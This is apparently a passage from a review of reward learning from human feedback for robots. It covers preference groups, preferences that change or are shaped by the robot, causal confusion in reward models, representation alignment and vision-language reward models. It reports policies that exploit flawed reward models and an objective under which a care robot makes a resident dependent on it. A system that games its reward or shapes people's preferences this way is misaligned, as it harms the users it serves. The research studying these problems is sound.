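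The experiments tested PREC on four simulated walking and running bodies with 30 scripted users. Each user gave different weights to three qualities, such as energy efficiency, stable posture and a regular gait, and called a clip good if its weighted score exceeded 0.5. With 50 labels per user and five groups, PREC scored 0.54 on a standard measure of how cleanly the groups separate, where 1 is perfect. The best competitor scored 0.27, even though it had direct access to the three qualities. With two groups, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.64 and 0.62.

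The researchers then compared the policies on average user satisfaction, average satisfaction among the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean of satisfaction, which penalises inequality. With 50 or 100 accurate labels per user, PREC with three or five groups did best on all three measures for all four bodies. The pattern mostly held when noise changed 16% or 28% of the labels. Grouping still served some users badly. For the four-legged "Ant", satisfaction averaged 0.47 out of 1 across the PREC versions, but only 0.17 among the worst-off 30%.

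The advantage depends on how many labels each person gives. On the one-legged hopper, PREC clearly beat individual policies with 10 to 50 labels per user, but with 500 labels the individual policies had the highest average and geometric mean. Pooling everyone's labels was best or nearly best for the worst-off users when labels were scarce, but got much worse between 100 and 500 labels, as more conflicting judgements came in.

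Giving five hundred labels would take less than an hour at the speed of Christiano and colleagues' labellers. Judging an exoskeleton may require walking in it for every label, but for robots that people can judge from recordings, scarce data is a fairly weak reason to put users in groups.

The need for validation is a better reason to limit the number of policies. In the United States, powered leg exoskeletons for medical use are prescription devices that need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A manufacturer could put five policies through that process, but not a new one for every patient. Kim and colleagues therefore let the manufacturer choose $K$ based on how strict the regulator is. Someone would also have to validate the assignment of users to groups, since a gait that is safe for one patient may be wrong for another. PREC has not yet been tested with real people's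 preferences or on a physical robot.

### Preferences that shift with familiarity

Sorting people into groups by preference helps only if their preferences stay stable. In *Living with Robots*, Koay, Syrdal and colleagues (2007) had 12 people spend eight sessions with a robot over five weeks, in a house near their university. In three of the sessions, the robot approached people and they pressed a button when it was close enough. The average distance was 565 mm in the first week, 570 mm in the second and 514 mm in the fifth, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The robot's purpose in approaching made a larger difference. People let it come to 499 mm when it brought something for them to examine, compared with 583 mm when it was only passing through.

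*More Than a Feeling* reports a much faster change. Its 28 participants accepted an average distance of 0.35 m in their first trial and 0.19 m in their second. In either study, labels from first encounters would have trained the robot to stay further away than people soon came to want.

Familiarity can also make a new policy look better than it is. In *The impact of gait pattern personalization*, a pilot study of a walking exoskeleton, comfort ratings rose over the session whichever gait the machine imposed. People did not rate the personalised gait higher than the standard one. A company that collected ratings before and after an update could easily credit the update with an improvement that came from practice.

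People's preferences also depend on how they watch the robot. *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025) compared the same people's choices between the same robot paths in virtual reality and on a flat screen. Where the choices differed, people had favoured shorter, more direct paths on the screen, which could bring the robot closer to the person. Most robot labelling uses ordinary video, so it may understate how much room people want from a robot in person.

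Preferences can change within a single trip, as when drivers adapt to the traffic around them. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) models this by giving the person a hidden "preference mode" that shifts with the behaviour of other agents, and learns the reward for each mode and how the modes change. A predictable change like this is fairly easy to accommodate, because the person would presumably endorse it.

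### Preferences that the robot changes

It is harder to say what a robot should do when its own behaviour causes the change. *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* (2022) argues that a social robot which adapts to its user will alter the user's habits, and that new habits can produce new preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, work out what follows for training. Let $\theta_t$ stand for the person's state of mind at time $t$, and $R_{\theta_t}$ for the reward that someone in that state would assign. Two natural objectives are

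$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t), \qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t)$$

The real-time objective scores each moment by what the person wants at that moment, and the initial objective scores every moment by what they wanted at the start.

Their main example is a recommender system that can turn its user into a conspiracy theorist, but a care robot can face the same choice. Suppose a resident likes to make her own tea because it keeps her moving. If the robot brings her tea unasked, she rates that −10. She then gets used to being served and rates the next time +10, though a day of making her own tea would bring back the old preference. Letting her make her own always scores 0. Over ten days, serving her every day scores $-10 + 9\times10 = 80$ under the real-time objective, so the best policy under that objective is to make her dependent on the robot.

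The initial objective gives −100 points for serving her, so the robot leaves her alone. But if the robot arrives after another carer has accustomed her to being served, the same objective gives 100 points for serving her every day, and she never gets her old habit back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Fitting a reward model once and then optimising it is, on one reading of the method, close to optimising the initial objective.

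Shortening the period over which the policy plans removes some incentives to influence people but can create others. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment for changing preferences. Each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the only acceptable action was to do nothing.

The scores alone don't determine which influence is undesirable. If the tea were replaced with physiotherapy that the resident hates at first but is later glad of, every score would stay the same, but most people would want the robot to persist. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes more generally that judging systems by whether they satisfy expressed preferences cannot distinguish systems that respect people from systems that shape what people want.

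### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the problem is treating preferences as the target at all. They start from the claim that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. A resident who prefers that the robot stay outside the bathroom may be modest, dislike its noise, or worry about tripping over it. She would make the same choice between two videos in each case, but a quieter motor would remove only the objection to noise.

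They also argue that preferences are incomplete. A person may have to choose between privacy and having help at hand if she falls, and find neither option better without finding them equal. If they were equal, a slight improvement to either would make her prefer it. A single reward can't represent this because it has to rank the two options or tie them, and a policy trained on a ranking will push her steadily towards one option when she hasn't decided between them.

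The third premise is that a preference isn't justified just because someone holds it. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, describes how to satisfy preferences but not which ones should be satisfied. People also adapt their preferences to what is available, so a resident of an understaffed care home may stop wanting to go outside. If her earlier and later preferences conflict, choosing between them requires a standard other than preference.

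Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should meet the normative standards that fit its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. They observe that labellers already apply such standards when a researcher asks how well a robot achieved its goal. On this view, the labels are evidence about what it means to do the task well, rather than about anyone's private reward function.

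A care robot's role would be something like a good assistant's. It would admit uncertainty about what the resident wants, help her make hard choices but leave the decisions to her, give her lasting values some priority over a passing request, and avoid harming others. If her daughter wants the robot to check on her every hour at night and she wants to be left alone, training on pooled labels would favor whichever preference was more common among the labelers. A norm might instead give the resident control of her own room except in an emergency. Each user would still choose how close the robot stands, because that choice barely affects anyone else.

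Defenders of the preference view have a good reply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another, and that covers most of what robots currently do, including folding laundry and peeling potatoes. For broader roles, engineers would still have to learn the norms from people's judgements, quite possibly with the same comparisons and loss. Norms can also be paternalistic. If an old woman would rather risk a fall than be watched, a committee of relatives, insurers and manufacturers might well overrule her, and a system that follows her choices protects her from that. Defenders can add that the preferences that count are the ones she would have if she were well informed, which deals with simple mistakes but not with the tea example.

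I find no such protection written into the norm-based proposal in a form that an engineer could use.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that they cannot give definitive criteria for a good assistant and that society will have to decide them. They don't specify who would decide the criteria for a care robot, how much say the resident would have, or which changes in her preferences count as legitimate. Where people haven't agreed on norms, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using those that people would hypothetically agree to. Someone would still have to work out what the resident and her daughter would have agreed about the hourly checks, and they may dispute the answer.

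## Learning which features of a scene people care about

Even with a single user whose preferences never change, a reward model has to learn which features of a scene the user was judging. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't ensure this, because it is low whenever the scores predict the recorded choices, whatever features the scores depend on. RLHF assumes that, with enough comparisons, the model will still learn to score where the gripper touches the bag of chips and ignore the colour of the table.

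Comparisons also provide little information. Each has two possible answers, so 200 comparisons supply at most 200 bits, whereas one colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. If the robot made all its edge grasps in the morning and all its squeezes in the afternoon, a reward model could predict every choice from the light on the table.

### Causal confusion

Researchers call it causal confusion when a model relies on something that accompanied good behaviour in its training data but did not make that behaviour good. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from the video game CoinRun, where the coin always lies to the right during training. Agents can learn to run to the right instead of going for the coin.

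In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) looked for the same mistake in reward models for three simulated robot tasks. A computer generated the comparisons from each task's true reward. Each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons, far more than a robot's user would provide, and its input contained all the information needed to calculate the true reward.

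| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The feeding robot often moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. In nearly all the training attempts, the spoon approached from the front, so the reward model could give higher rewards for moving the spoon further back instead of closer to the mouth. A spoon 30 cm in front of the mouth has a signed distance of 30 cm, a spoon at the mouth 0 cm, and a spoon 10 cm behind it −10 cm. A reward that rises as this distance falls ranks the training attempts correctly, but it also scores the spoon behind the mouth higher than the spoon at the mouth.

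In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and spinning let the robot move faster than it ever had in that data. The reward models scored the bad policies higher than the successful ones, so the poor results were not a failure of reinforcement learning. In the feeding task, the reward model gave the failing policy an average of 277 and the successful one 124.

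Tien and colleagues use the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a reward model does well on new comparisons but a policy optimised against it does badly by the true reward. Held-out comparisons can't reveal the problem if they show the same kinds of behaviour as the training set. In one set of experiments, reward models that correctly predicted 99.5% of validation comparisons led to worse policies than models that correctly predicted 98.5%. Larger networks did not reliably help. Penalising the policy for leaving the reward model's training data did not reliably help either, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too.

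Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, improved the reaching policy almost in proportion to the number removed. It did little for feeding, where the robot had misread an input that mattered. When the feeding reward model could not observe the food, a relevant input, success fell from 97% to 4%, and the robot spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food. So a robot may be able to do a job without a sensor that its reward model needs.

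The scratching task became learnable only when the researchers added an input that indicated whether a proper scratch had happened. The model's inputs already included the positions and forces that define a scratch, but it had not learned to combine them, even from 52,326 comparisons.

### Teaching the representation first

If finding the right features is the hard part, people's effort might be better spent on that than on the reward. In the talk abstract *Aligning Robot and Human Representations*, Bobu calls this a "divide and conquer" approach, in which people teach the robot a good representation and the robot then uses it to learn particular tasks. Bobu's example of a bad representation is an assistive robot that moved a cup within inches of her face. The motion avoided collisions, but the robot had no feature for personal space.

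Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, reviewed over 100 papers and set out four requirements for a representation:

- it should capture everything relevant to what the person wants;
- it should leave out what is irrelevant, to avoid spurious correlations;
- the robot should be able to recover the person's representation from it with little human effort;
- people should be able to interpret it.

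They turn these into an optimisation problem. Let $o_R$ be what the robot observes and $o_H$ what the person observes of the same events. The representations $\phi_R$ and $\phi_H$ convert these observations into shorter lists of numbers. The aim is to find the $\phi_R$ that maximises

$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{s}\big\lVert F^{\top}\phi_R(o_R)-\phi_H(o_H)\big\rVert^2 \;-\; \lambda\,\dim(\Phi_R)$$

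The sum runs over everything that could happen. The matrix $F$ translates the robot's numbers into the person's, and the sum measures the error left by the best translation. Restricting the translation to a linear one meets the requirement of easy recovery, because a simple translation takes few labels to learn. The last term penalises the length of the robot's list. Bobu and colleagues argue that interpretability largely follows without its own term in the formula, since a robot that can translate its representation can show people examples of it.

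Suppose the owner of the chips cares about two features, the distance from the gripper to the bag's edge and the force of the grip, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. A robot that represents only those two features gets a score of −0.2. Adding the colour of the table lowers the score to −0.3. Leaving out force shortens the list, but if the missing information adds an error of 5, the score is −5.1.

Nobody can solve this problem directly, because nobody can write down $\phi_H$. The length of the list is also a crude measure of relevance, since one number can describe lighting as easily as force. The formula is more useful for comparing the options, which differ mainly in what they demand of people:

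| Representation | What people have to supply | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw observations | A huge and varied set of examples of the task | Spurious correlations |
| A list of named features | A definition of each feature, or lessons in it | Someone may leave a feature out |
| A network trained without human labels | A substitute task, such as reconstructing the image | It may capture the wrong things |
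| A network trained on human labels | Judgements that teach the representation | More work for the user |
| A graph of objects and their relations | The objects and relations, or large datasets for learning them | It may lack information and takes effort to maintain |

Bobu and colleagues conclude that more structure improves alignment but always requires more human effort. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence for this. In one study they cite, networks trained with human supervision matched a reference representation up to 60% better than raw observations did. In another, rewards built on features that people had taught one at a time had a third of the error of rewards learned from raw observations, but this advantage disappeared when the taught features were noisy.

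### How RAPL works

Tian and colleagues aligned the chip-bag robot with a method of this kind, Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL). It uses the user's judgements to train a vision encoder, which turns each camera image into a list of numbers. A fixed formula then determines the reward.

The user ranks three videos. RAPL takes the best one, $i$, as an anchor and assumes that the middle one, $j$, resembles it more than the worst one, $k$, does. If $d$ is the distance between two videos in the robot's representation, the model of the user's judgement is

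$$P(j \text{ is closer to } i \text{ than } k \text{ is}) = \frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)}+e^{-d(i,k)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with negative distances in place of returns. If the middle video is at distance 1 from the anchor and the worst is at distance 3, the probability of the user's ranking is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. Training adjusts the encoder to make the user's rankings more probable, so videos that the user rates alike move closer together and the rest move apart.

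Two videos rarely show the same thing at the same moment, so RAPL compares them by optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Each frame of a $T$-frame video carries a weight of $1/T$. A transport plan $\mu$ says how much weight to move from each frame of one video to each frame of the other, and moving it costs more the more the encoded frames differ. The distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

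$$d = \sum_{t}\sum_{t'} c\big(\phi(o_t),\phi(o'_{t'})\big)\,\mu^*_{t,t'}$$

Take two videos with two frames each. Matching the frames in order involves differences of 0.2 and 0.4, while matching them crosswise involves two differences of 0.8. Each frame has a weight of one half, so the orderly plan costs $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.4=0.3$ and the crossed plan costs 0.8. The distance is 0.3. (In practice the algorithm slightly blurs the plan to make it faster to compute.)

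Once the encoder is ready, the same calculation gives the reward. The robot compares its attempt with a video of behaviour the user likes, and the reward for each frame is the negative of that frame's share of the cost. In the example, the rewards are −0.1 and −0.2. This gives the robot feedback at every step without the need to train another network to produce a score.

RAPL depends on two simplifications. It treats the user's rankings as judgments of resemblance, but a robot that holds the bag perfectly and drops it at the last moment may come last in the ranking even though most of its video looks like the best one. The transport plan also ignores the order of the frames, so a video played backwards is the same distance from a reference video as the original. A robot that takes the chips out of a cupboard could score as well as one that puts them away, unless individual frames show the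 difference.

### Evidence for RAPL

In simulation, a computer made all the judgments using a known reward. On two toy tasks in which simple shapes pushed objects, RAPL's policies succeeded about as often as policies trained on the true reward. Plain RLHF, which learned a score directly from the same 150 ranked triplets, was competitive on these tasks.

The gap was much wider on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. In a cluttered version, it had to do this with two rectangular blocks and leave four cubes alone. Rank correlation measures how well each learned reward ordered moments in the same way as the true reward, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none:

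| Rank correlation with the true reward | Two objects | With clutter | Two objects, different arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Plain RLHF | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Clutter lowered plain RLHF's correlation but not RAPL's. Tian and colleagues also mapped which parts of the image affected each encoder most. Plain RLHF's encoder relied heavily on the robot's arm and the background, whereas RAPL's relied on the objects and the goal. With 300 triplets, plain RLHF's encoder relied a little more on the objects, and its policy improved slightly.

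Policies trained on RAPL's reward succeeded about 70% of the time, close to the rate with the true reward. The alternatives rarely got above 10%. RAPL's success rate fell slowly as the researchers used fewer labeled triplets, to about 65% with 100, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25.

The last column of the table shows results for an encoder that learned only from videos of a Franka arm and then scored a Kuka arm, which looks different. The Kuka policy did about as well as one trained on the true reward, while the other policies stayed near zero. If this holds on real hardware, a user could rank videos of one robot and reuse the result on another, avoiding some physical trials.

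RAPL's reward compares each attempt with the closest of 10 expert videos, which plain RLHF did not use, so the comparison between the two methods doesn't isolate the effect of aligning the representation. The videos can't account for the whole difference, though, because several other encoders used the same transport-based reward and still failed. The policies also received exact object positions from the simulator, so only the rewards were computed from images.

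On the real arm, a user ranked 20 sets of videos per task. RAPL learned a reward from these rankings and used it to produce 200 synthetic ones, and DPO trained the policy on the synthetic rankings. The user graded 15 attempts per task, as in the earlier test with 100 hand-labelled rankings.

| Share of good behaviour | Cup | Fork | Chip bag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before alignment | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
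| Plain RLHF, 20 rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Plain RLHF, 60 rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| RAPL, 20 rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 rankings by hand, no reward model | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Averaged over the tasks, RAPL with 20 hand-made rankings did as well as training on 100. A difference of 0.1 is only one or two attempts, so the ordering within each task means little. The gap between RAPL and plain RLHF with the same 20 rankings is larger and appears in all three tasks. Plain RLHF did no better on average than the policy it started from, so the synthetic rankings it produced were apparently close to useless.

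### Labels that carry reasons

A person who chooses between two videos can usually explain why. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue. A model that has learned to prefer red makes no mistakes until the large box is blue and the small one is red. If the person had given the reason "because it picks up the large box", that would have ruled out colour as the basis for the choice.

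Their method, ReCouPLe, turns the reason into a list of numbers $\psi$ with a frozen language model. It does the same for the task description, giving $\theta$, and a trainable encoder turns the trajectory into $\phi$. The reward is the inner product $\phi^{\top}\theta$. ReCouPLe splits the trajectory's list into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

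$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi^{\top}\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi-\phi_{\parallel}$$

Each part contributes its own share of the reward. The Bradley–Terry loss applies only to the reason's share, and a second loss penalises any difference between the two trajectories' remaining shares. Another term prevents the reason's share from making up the whole reward, since the remainder may also contain useful information about the task.

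Suppose the encoder uses two numbers, one for size and one for redness, and the user's reason points along size. Picking up the large red box is encoded as $(2,3)$ and picking up the small blue box as $(1,0)$. With $\theta=(1,1)$ the rewards are 5 and 1, so an ordinary model predicts the user's choice with 98% confidence and has little left to learn. If the colours are swapped, the large blue box gets a reward of 2 and the small red one gets 4, so the robot picks the wrong box. On the original pair, ReCouPLe splits the gap of 4 into 1 for the reason's share, which gives only 73% confidence, and 3 for the remainder, which it penalises. Training therefore widens the gap in size and shrinks the gap in redness.

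When training starts, the direction for "the cube is larger" has no connection to size in the robot's images. If every large cube were red, the encoder could satisfy the losses by placing redness along that direction. Hwang and colleagues avoided this by training on several tasks together. The larger cube was red in the picking and pulling tasks and blue in the pushing and placing tasks, but the reason stayed the same, so only size matched the reason in every task.

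They then swapped the colours and checked how often each image-based reward model preferred the right trajectory:

| Accuracy after swapping colours | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons from one task | 17% | 61% | 46% | 5% |
| Comparisons from all four tasks | 53% | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| The same, with reasons | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the single-task models for picking and pulling had mostly learned colour. Training on varied tasks helped considerably even without reasons, and adding reasons removed most of the remaining errors. In a version that used object positions instead of images, accuracy on picking rose from 54% to 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, although the model given reasons also had a second task to learn from. Using sixteen different wordings of the reason worked only slightly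 better than using one.

A stricter test used a blue background for good behaviour and a grey one for bad in one task, reversed the colours in another, and included four or five different reasons per task. After the colours were swapped, ordinary single-task models were right in 23% and 11% of comparisons, while the best version of ReCouPLe was right in 79% and 90%. That version allows some difference in the remainder as long as the reason's share dominates, which makes sense when no single reason explains everything.

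A program generated all of these choices and reasons, and all the experiments took place in simulation. Real people may give incomplete reasons, or reasons they thought of after choosing. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar method, which trains a reward model on preferences and reasons together and adds the model's score to the task reward.

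### Moving the laptop instead of the robot

People can also single out a feature without describing it. If someone pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, the push also moves the arm further from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these could have been the reason for it. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let the person move the laptop instead. The robot's motion stays the same, so only the moved object can explain the correction.

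In one test, a harmless cup stood beside the laptop. None of the models trained on corrections to the arm identified which object mattered, and all of them learned to avoid the area where both had stood. With scene edits, a model built on hand-designed relations between the gripper and each object learned to avoid the laptop, but more flexible graph networks marked too wide an area as off limits. Ngui and colleagues made the corrections themselves, so their results don't show whether ordinary users would think of moving the laptop.

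The robot can help by naming the feature it is uncertain about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm does this before asking for demonstrations, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies the idea to comparisons. Someone who knows that the robot is uncertain about the laptop can ignore other differences between two videos. This works only for features the robot can already name, so it wouldn't have helped with personal space.

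### Learning from what users explore

Ranking videos and giving reasons is tedious, so Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, collected labels from what people were already doing as they customised a robot. Twenty-five people chose the animations, sounds and head movements that Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helps find lost items, would use to show, for example, that it was searching. They had thousands of animations and head movements and 867 sounds to choose from, and they scrolled through previews and tried out the ones that looked interesting.

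The method, CLEA, treats each tried behaviour as explored and the others on the same screen as ignored. It draws two behaviours from one group and one from the other, and trains an encoder with the loss

$$\max\big[d(A,P)-d(A,N)+\alpha,\;0\big]$$

where $A$ and $P$ come from the same group, $N$ comes from the other, and $\alpha$ is a margin. With a margin of 1, distances of 1 and 3 give no loss, because the pair from the same group is already close enough. Distances of 3 and 1 give a loss of 3. RAPL's triplets rest on rankings by quality, but CLEA's require only that someone found a behaviour worth a look.

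On average, each person tried 73 behaviours, at about 9 seconds each. Answering a direct question about which of three behaviours was best took 27 seconds. Dennler and colleagues then had 42 new people rank behaviours and tested the encoders against the four requirements that Bobu and colleagues had proposed. The encoder that best predicted rankings of animations and sounds combined CLEA with an autoencoder, a network that learns by reconstructing its input. For head movements, CLEA only tied with an untrained network with random weights.

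The researchers also tested how quickly a simple weighted sum of the encoder's outputs could match a new user's taste. A version of CLEA did best in 13 of 15 combinations of behaviour type and list length. USC RASC, the robotics centre at the University of Southern California, reports that CLEA needed 80% less data than methods without human labels. The match was still loose, with a best score in any combination of 0.44, where 1 would be perfect.

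Users' exploration reveals distinctions that a physical description misses. Gestures of fear and excitement can involve almost the same joint angles, so an autoencoder places them close together, but users treat them very differently. However, people explore most when a robot is new, and an owner who has found a favourite setting may stop supplying data. The study also covered only harmless signals, and letting users try whatever looks interesting would be a poor way to collect labels for a robot that handles knives or hot drinks.

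### Whether large pretrained encoders remove the problem

These methods matter partly because encoders trained on many images don't necessarily represent scenes as people do. When Tian and colleagues used three standard encoders with the same transport-based reward as RAPL, the results had rank correlations between −0.17 and 0.12 with the true reward. Fine-tuning one of the encoders on images of the task, without human labels, raised its correlation to 0.19 at most. In Dennler and colleagues' study, a large pretrained video model did worse on head movements than the random network at four of the five list lengths.

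These encoders are several years old, and newer ones separate objects from backgrounds well. *GIRL* (2026) notes that the output of DINOv2, a widely used image encoder, changes little when only the background changes but sharply when the posture of the foreground figure changes. This would keep the light on the table from affecting a reward model, but the model would still have to learn whether to avoid the laptop or the cup, since both are foreground objects.

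Most of the recent evidence concerns policies, which use the same kinds of encoder. Qi and Yang (2026), in *RoboMP-DINOv2*, point out that DINOv2's training never identifies which regions of an image matter for a given task. In seven simulated tasks with added clutter, a policy using DINOv2 succeeded 41% of the time, while a version that received outlines of the relevant objects, and had extra layers to process them, succeeded 60% of the time. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) found that policies succeeded less often with every encoder it compared, including one from the recent Qwen3.5 model, when the lighting changed or a book and a toy appeared on the table.

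Large models that also take in language can use the instruction as another source of information. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports that VLAs built on different vision-language models vary widely in how readily they rely on visual shortcuts such as the viewpoint. The shortcuts arise in the early layers, and the models differ in how far later layers use the instruction to correct them. A training method that discourages shortcuts often eliminated them. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that general-purpose vision-language models are not yet reliable in every setting when used directly as judges.

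A language model can also use common sense to pick out the relevant features of a scene, while a separate reward model does the scoring. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues at MIT (2025) gave GPT-4o an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop", and a description of the 19 numbers the robot used to represent the scene. GPT-4o marked which numbers were relevant. The reward model then learned from demonstrations and was penalized whenever random noise in a number marked irrelevant changed its score. A model that simply took the instruction as an input needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform equally well.

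With clear instructions, GPT-4o found every relevant number, although about 21% of those it marked were irrelevant. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", it missed 9% of the relevant numbers, and nearly half of those it marked were irrelevant. Deleting the unmarked numbers made the reward model much more sensitive to these errors than the penalty did. On a real robot arm, the penalty reduced the shortfall from the best available trajectory by 45% with GPT-4o's choices and by 59% with perfect choices. GPT-4o could choose only from numbers that engineers had listed, which included positions and angles but nothing about how firmly the robot gripped the mug.

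## Reward models that approve of bad robot behaviour

People label only a sample of a robot's behaviour, and the reward model scores the rest. RLHF therefore depends on the scores staying accurate for whatever the policy does next, including behaviour that nobody had seen when the labels were collected. When the model scores a good grasp too low, training loses a useful example, but a high score for crushing a bag of chips trains the robot to crush more bags.

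In robotics, the reward model is increasingly a general-purpose one that no user of the robot has trained. It takes a video and a written instruction and returns a score, which can serve as a reward for reinforcement learning, a filter for training data or a way to compare policies. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy divide these models into three families and tested one from each:

- ReWiND represents models trained with synthetic failures. It learns to give scores that rise steadily from 0 to 1 over a successful demonstration, and lower scores when the video plays backwards.
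- GVL represents prompted VLMs. It gives a general VLM (GPT-5 in this test) the frames of a video in random order and asks for a score from 0 to 100 for each. Shuffling makes it harder for the VLM to get by on scoring later frames higher.
- Robo-Dopamine represents fine-tuned VLMs. It has had further training on automatically generated progress labels, and it takes a picture of the goal as an extra input.

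### Agreement with human evaluators

The test used videos from the RoboArena benchmark. For each of 723 tasks, an evaluator had scored two to six attempts on a scale of 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues added up each reward model's scores over a video, then counted how often the model put two attempts in the same order as the evaluator. Random guessing would match the evaluator's order half the time.

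On picking up and placing objects, the three models agreed with the evaluators on 72% to 77% of pairs. Agreement fell as the tasks got harder, through pushing and pulling, opening and closing, stacking, reorienting and pouring. It was in the low to mid 60s for reorienting and pouring, and between 52% and 62% for using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard. The test had 427 pick-and-place tasks but only 47 with tools and 30 with pouring, so the exact figures for the hard tasks are uncertain. The overall decline is more convincing because it appears in all three models.

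Individual videos suggest that the models are too generous, which their poor ranking of pairs does not show by itself. In one video, which the researchers recorded on their own robot, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models' scores kept rising. In another, a robot pouring nuts from a cup spilled some beside the plate, and the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. The models had apparently learned to score signs of progress that usually accompany success, such as a lid getting closer to the table.

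### Adding examples of failure

Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of failure in its prompt, which required no retraining. They tried three versions:

| Added to the prompt | Effect on agreement with evaluators |
| --- | --- |
| Written descriptions of common failures at the task | Little or none |
| Descriptions and video frames of real failures | About 8% better on pick-and-place and on pushing and pulling |
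| Descriptions, frames and a score for every step | About 10% better even on pouring and tool use |

The descriptions came from evaluators' comments, which a language model condensed. They probably failed because the VLM could not connect a phrase such as "leaves the object unstable" with what an unstable object looks like from a particular camera. Video helped where failures were obvious, as when the gripper missed the object. On harder tasks the VLM also needed guidance on how much to lower its score for a mistake, and when. With step-by-step scores in the prompt, it sharply lowered its score at the moment a robot dropped a wiper.

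GVL generated those step-by-step scores itself. It scored each pair of attempts ten times, and the researchers kept a set of scores whose totals agreed with the evaluator's preference. They then used the losing attempt's scores as the example. A single human choice between two videos was enough to select a useful set of scores, which is encouraging for anyone who can't label every frame. However, the examples came from the same tasks as the test. The gains suggest that recorded failures of a task can help GVL judge that task, but they are weaker evidence about tasks with no recorded failures.

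### Why robot datasets contain so few failures

Physical trials are slow and costly, but robots already fail often, and most of those failures never reach a public dataset. Imitation learning copies whatever it trains on, so dataset builders remove the bad attempts. Companies also tend to keep safety-critical failures private. Tian and colleagues mostly ask laboratories to save the failures that happen during routine testing and deployment, rather than cause new ones.

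Synthetic failures are easier to produce than real ones, but they can differ from them in important ways. For example, a rewound video shows an object rising back into the gripper, whereas a dropped object falls. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can learn to recognise traces of the editing instead of the failure.

### Objections to collecting more bad data

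VLMs may not need more examples of failure, since the internet data they train on must already include many accidents. Tian and colleagues reply that such data rarely shows which robot behaviour a person would penalise. Newer evidence partly supports the objection. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources, asking only whether each attempt had succeeded. Models were scored on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures judged correctly. All five models built to detect robot failures scored below every general VLM except the smallest. They also scored below the models they had been fine-tuned from, because narrow training on failures had made them worse outside their own data.

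The best general model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored only 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. Gemma 4, the strongest model whose reasoning the researchers could inspect, tended to assume success when the video was ambiguous. Reasoning for longer did not correct this.

Another objection is that the models rely on cameras, which record neither force nor touch. Tian and colleagues answer that human evaluators could not feel the forces either and still judged the attempts. This is a good answer for the lid and the bowl, where the collision is visible, but it is weaker in general because RoboArena's evaluators were running the robots and may have seen things the cameras missed. In FailBench, no model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully seated. Cropping the video to the part that settled the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's average by 2.3 percentage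 points but hardly changed the assembly result.

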